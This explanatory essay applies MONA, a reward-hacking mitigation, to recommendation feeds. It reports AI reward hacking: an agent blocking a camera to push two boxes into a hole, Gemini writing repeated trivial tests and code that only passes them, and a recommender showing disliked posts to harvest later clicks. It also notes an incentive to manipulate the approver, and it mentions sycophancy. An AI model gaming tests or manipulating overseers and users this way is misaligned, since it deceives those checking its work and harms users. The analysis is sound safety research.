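If the video platform in *RecoMind* went back to its one-step policy, people would watch about 8 per cent fewer videos (1 − 1/1.0885). Few companies would accept that voluntarily. But the figure comes from one platform, and the gain in the offline music experiment by Matveev and colleagues was only about 2 per cent. The Kuaishou result is little help in estimating what myopic training gives up, because the paper doesn't describe its comparison system as myopic.

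Users would also lose out, because a myopic feed is not rewarded for recommending the first episode of a series that takes time to get into, or an introductory lesson that makes the next ten useful. Nor is it rewarded for showing a new user something unfamiliar to learn whether she likes it.

Long-term rewards have drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues, who built Pinterest's system for crediting later saves and downloads, say that reinforcement learning for retention typically needs carefully designed rewards and high-quality feedback. They mention another approach, which gives the ranking model users' stated intention to return. This is a step towards replacing measured results with human judgement, because it relies on what people expect to do.

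### Adding a forecast to a one-step reward

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025 for AI agents in general. It trains an agent one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

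rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA is meant to stop *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, through steps that work only in combination. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did this when it showed people posts they disliked in order to get clicks later. Under MONA, those posts would earn the recommender no credit for the later clicks, so it would show them only if the overseer thought they were a good idea.

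If the overseer could forecast perfectly, MONA would find the best possible policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent can therefore improve on its overseer, but only by one step of optimisation at a time.

### The blocked camera and the useless tests

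In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn 2 points by first blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

The researchers derived the approval from a policy that does the job as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates, taken from the data released with the original work.

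| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-term training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, which supports the complaint that myopia alone gives up too much. With noisy approval, it also needed to look several steps ahead to perform well, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

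In the other new case, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but useless. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, it earned less of the training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

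That result matters for recommenders because it shows how a method can look worse on the company's measure while doing the real job better. The researchers could discover this because they had good tests for programming, but a feed has no equivalent unless the platform asks its users.

### Stated costs and the first extension

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because an agent won't learn plans its overseer can't follow, whether harmful or excellent. Their example of an excellent plan is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first.

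MONA also does not prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. The MONA paper gives sycophancy as an example, so the method would not have prevented the harmful replies that Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned from ratings of single turns. It does not guarantee that an agent will avoid longer schemes either, because it only removes the reward for them.

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approver with models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. His best version never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so the low score may reflect too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence that the models prevented it, because an agent that can barely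 push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned the more complicated behaviour of blocking the camera.

### A feed with editors' forecasts

The published experiments with MONA don't involve recommenders, but a feed could use the same objective. Suppose a news site's editors estimate the later value of each type of story to readers. They express it in clicks, so a score of 0.15 means the later benefit is worth as much as a 15-percentage-point increase in today's chance of a click. Here is the result for the three stories used above to illustrate path-specific objectives, with invented scores.

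| Story today | Chance of a click today | Editors' forecast of later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick politics story | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Sport story | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| In-depth politics report | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The feed shows the in-depth report, which a purely myopic feed would not. The sport story's score stays at 0.02 even if the story makes the reader much keener on sport, so the recommender is not rewarded for that change. A path-specific objective leads to the same choice, but it requires a model of how the reader's preferences would have developed. Here the editors only have to judge which stories are worth reading, and their mistakes would make the feed worse but not manipulative.

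Farquhar and colleagues point out that a design covered above, in which a frozen model of a user's original tastes supplies the whole reward, is a special case of MONA with the immediate reward removed. They also rank several ways of producing approval by safety. Applied to a feed, their ranking looks like this, from safest to least safe:

| Source of the forecast | In a feed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
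| What the overseer would do next | An editor judges whether a story fits the feed she would put together herself | The feed can be no more inventive than the editor's own plan |
| The overseer's estimate of the action's value | An editor estimates how much readers will gain from a type of story | Editors may misjudge readers |
| A stronger predictor | A forecasting model or prediction market makes the estimate | It may reward manipulation that the editor hasn't noticed |
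| A simulation continued by the overseer | An editor chooses the later stories for simulated readers | The first story may steer the editor's later choices |
| A simulation continued by the system | Simulated readers use the feed for a month | It rewards any manipulation that works on the simulated readers |
| Real results | The platform counts return visits | This is ordinary long-term training |

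The ranking is uncomfortable for platforms because each row of the table uses more information about what happens to readers than the row above it, and would probably raise engagement. Pinterest's reward for later saves belongs in the bottom row.

### Who would approve, and how many times

Editors are accountable and can explain their scores, but they would gain influence over what millions of people read. They also work for the company, and if their managers judge them by retention, they will learn to give high scores to whatever brings people back.

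Users have a better claim to say what is valuable to them, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks. The timing of the question also matters. Asking people a month later whether a story was worthwhile gives a more informed answer, but the recommendation will have affected that answer, so a feed could score well by making people easier to please. Asking them beforehand which kinds of story they expect to value avoids this problem but relies on their guesses.

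Nobody can score every item by hand. X's system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts per visit, so a thousand visits would involve up to 1.7 million judgements. Scoring 500 types of post, with five people judging each, takes only 2,500 judgements. But scoring by type is crude. Publishers would soon present quick stories as in-depth reports, and a score that suits most readers could be wrong for a gambler who is trying to stop. A model trained to extend the editors' judgement to individual posts would make finer distinctions, but the recommender would tend to favour the posts that this model overrates. MONA does not solve this single-step problem.

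The approver can also be influenced. Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever provides its approval at the current step, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. A recommender that only selects from existing posts, using scores that editors fixed in advance, has little opportunity to do this, but one that writes its own headlines or explains its choices to the editors has much more. If users provide the scores, those scores reflect views that years of earlier feeds have already shaped. MONA doesn't reward today's recommendations for changing how users answer next year's survey, but they may still change those answers.

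Platforms would eventually have to update the scores, and the updates could also bring back long-term incentives. Suppose editors review their forecasts each quarter and raise the score of any type of story whose readers came back more often. The editors are then an outer loop that selects for retention, including retention gained by changing people. But if they never look at results, their mistakes persist. A compromise would be to let editors see the results but require a reason for each change that readers could accept, such as that people learned something from the stories, and not merely that they came back more often.
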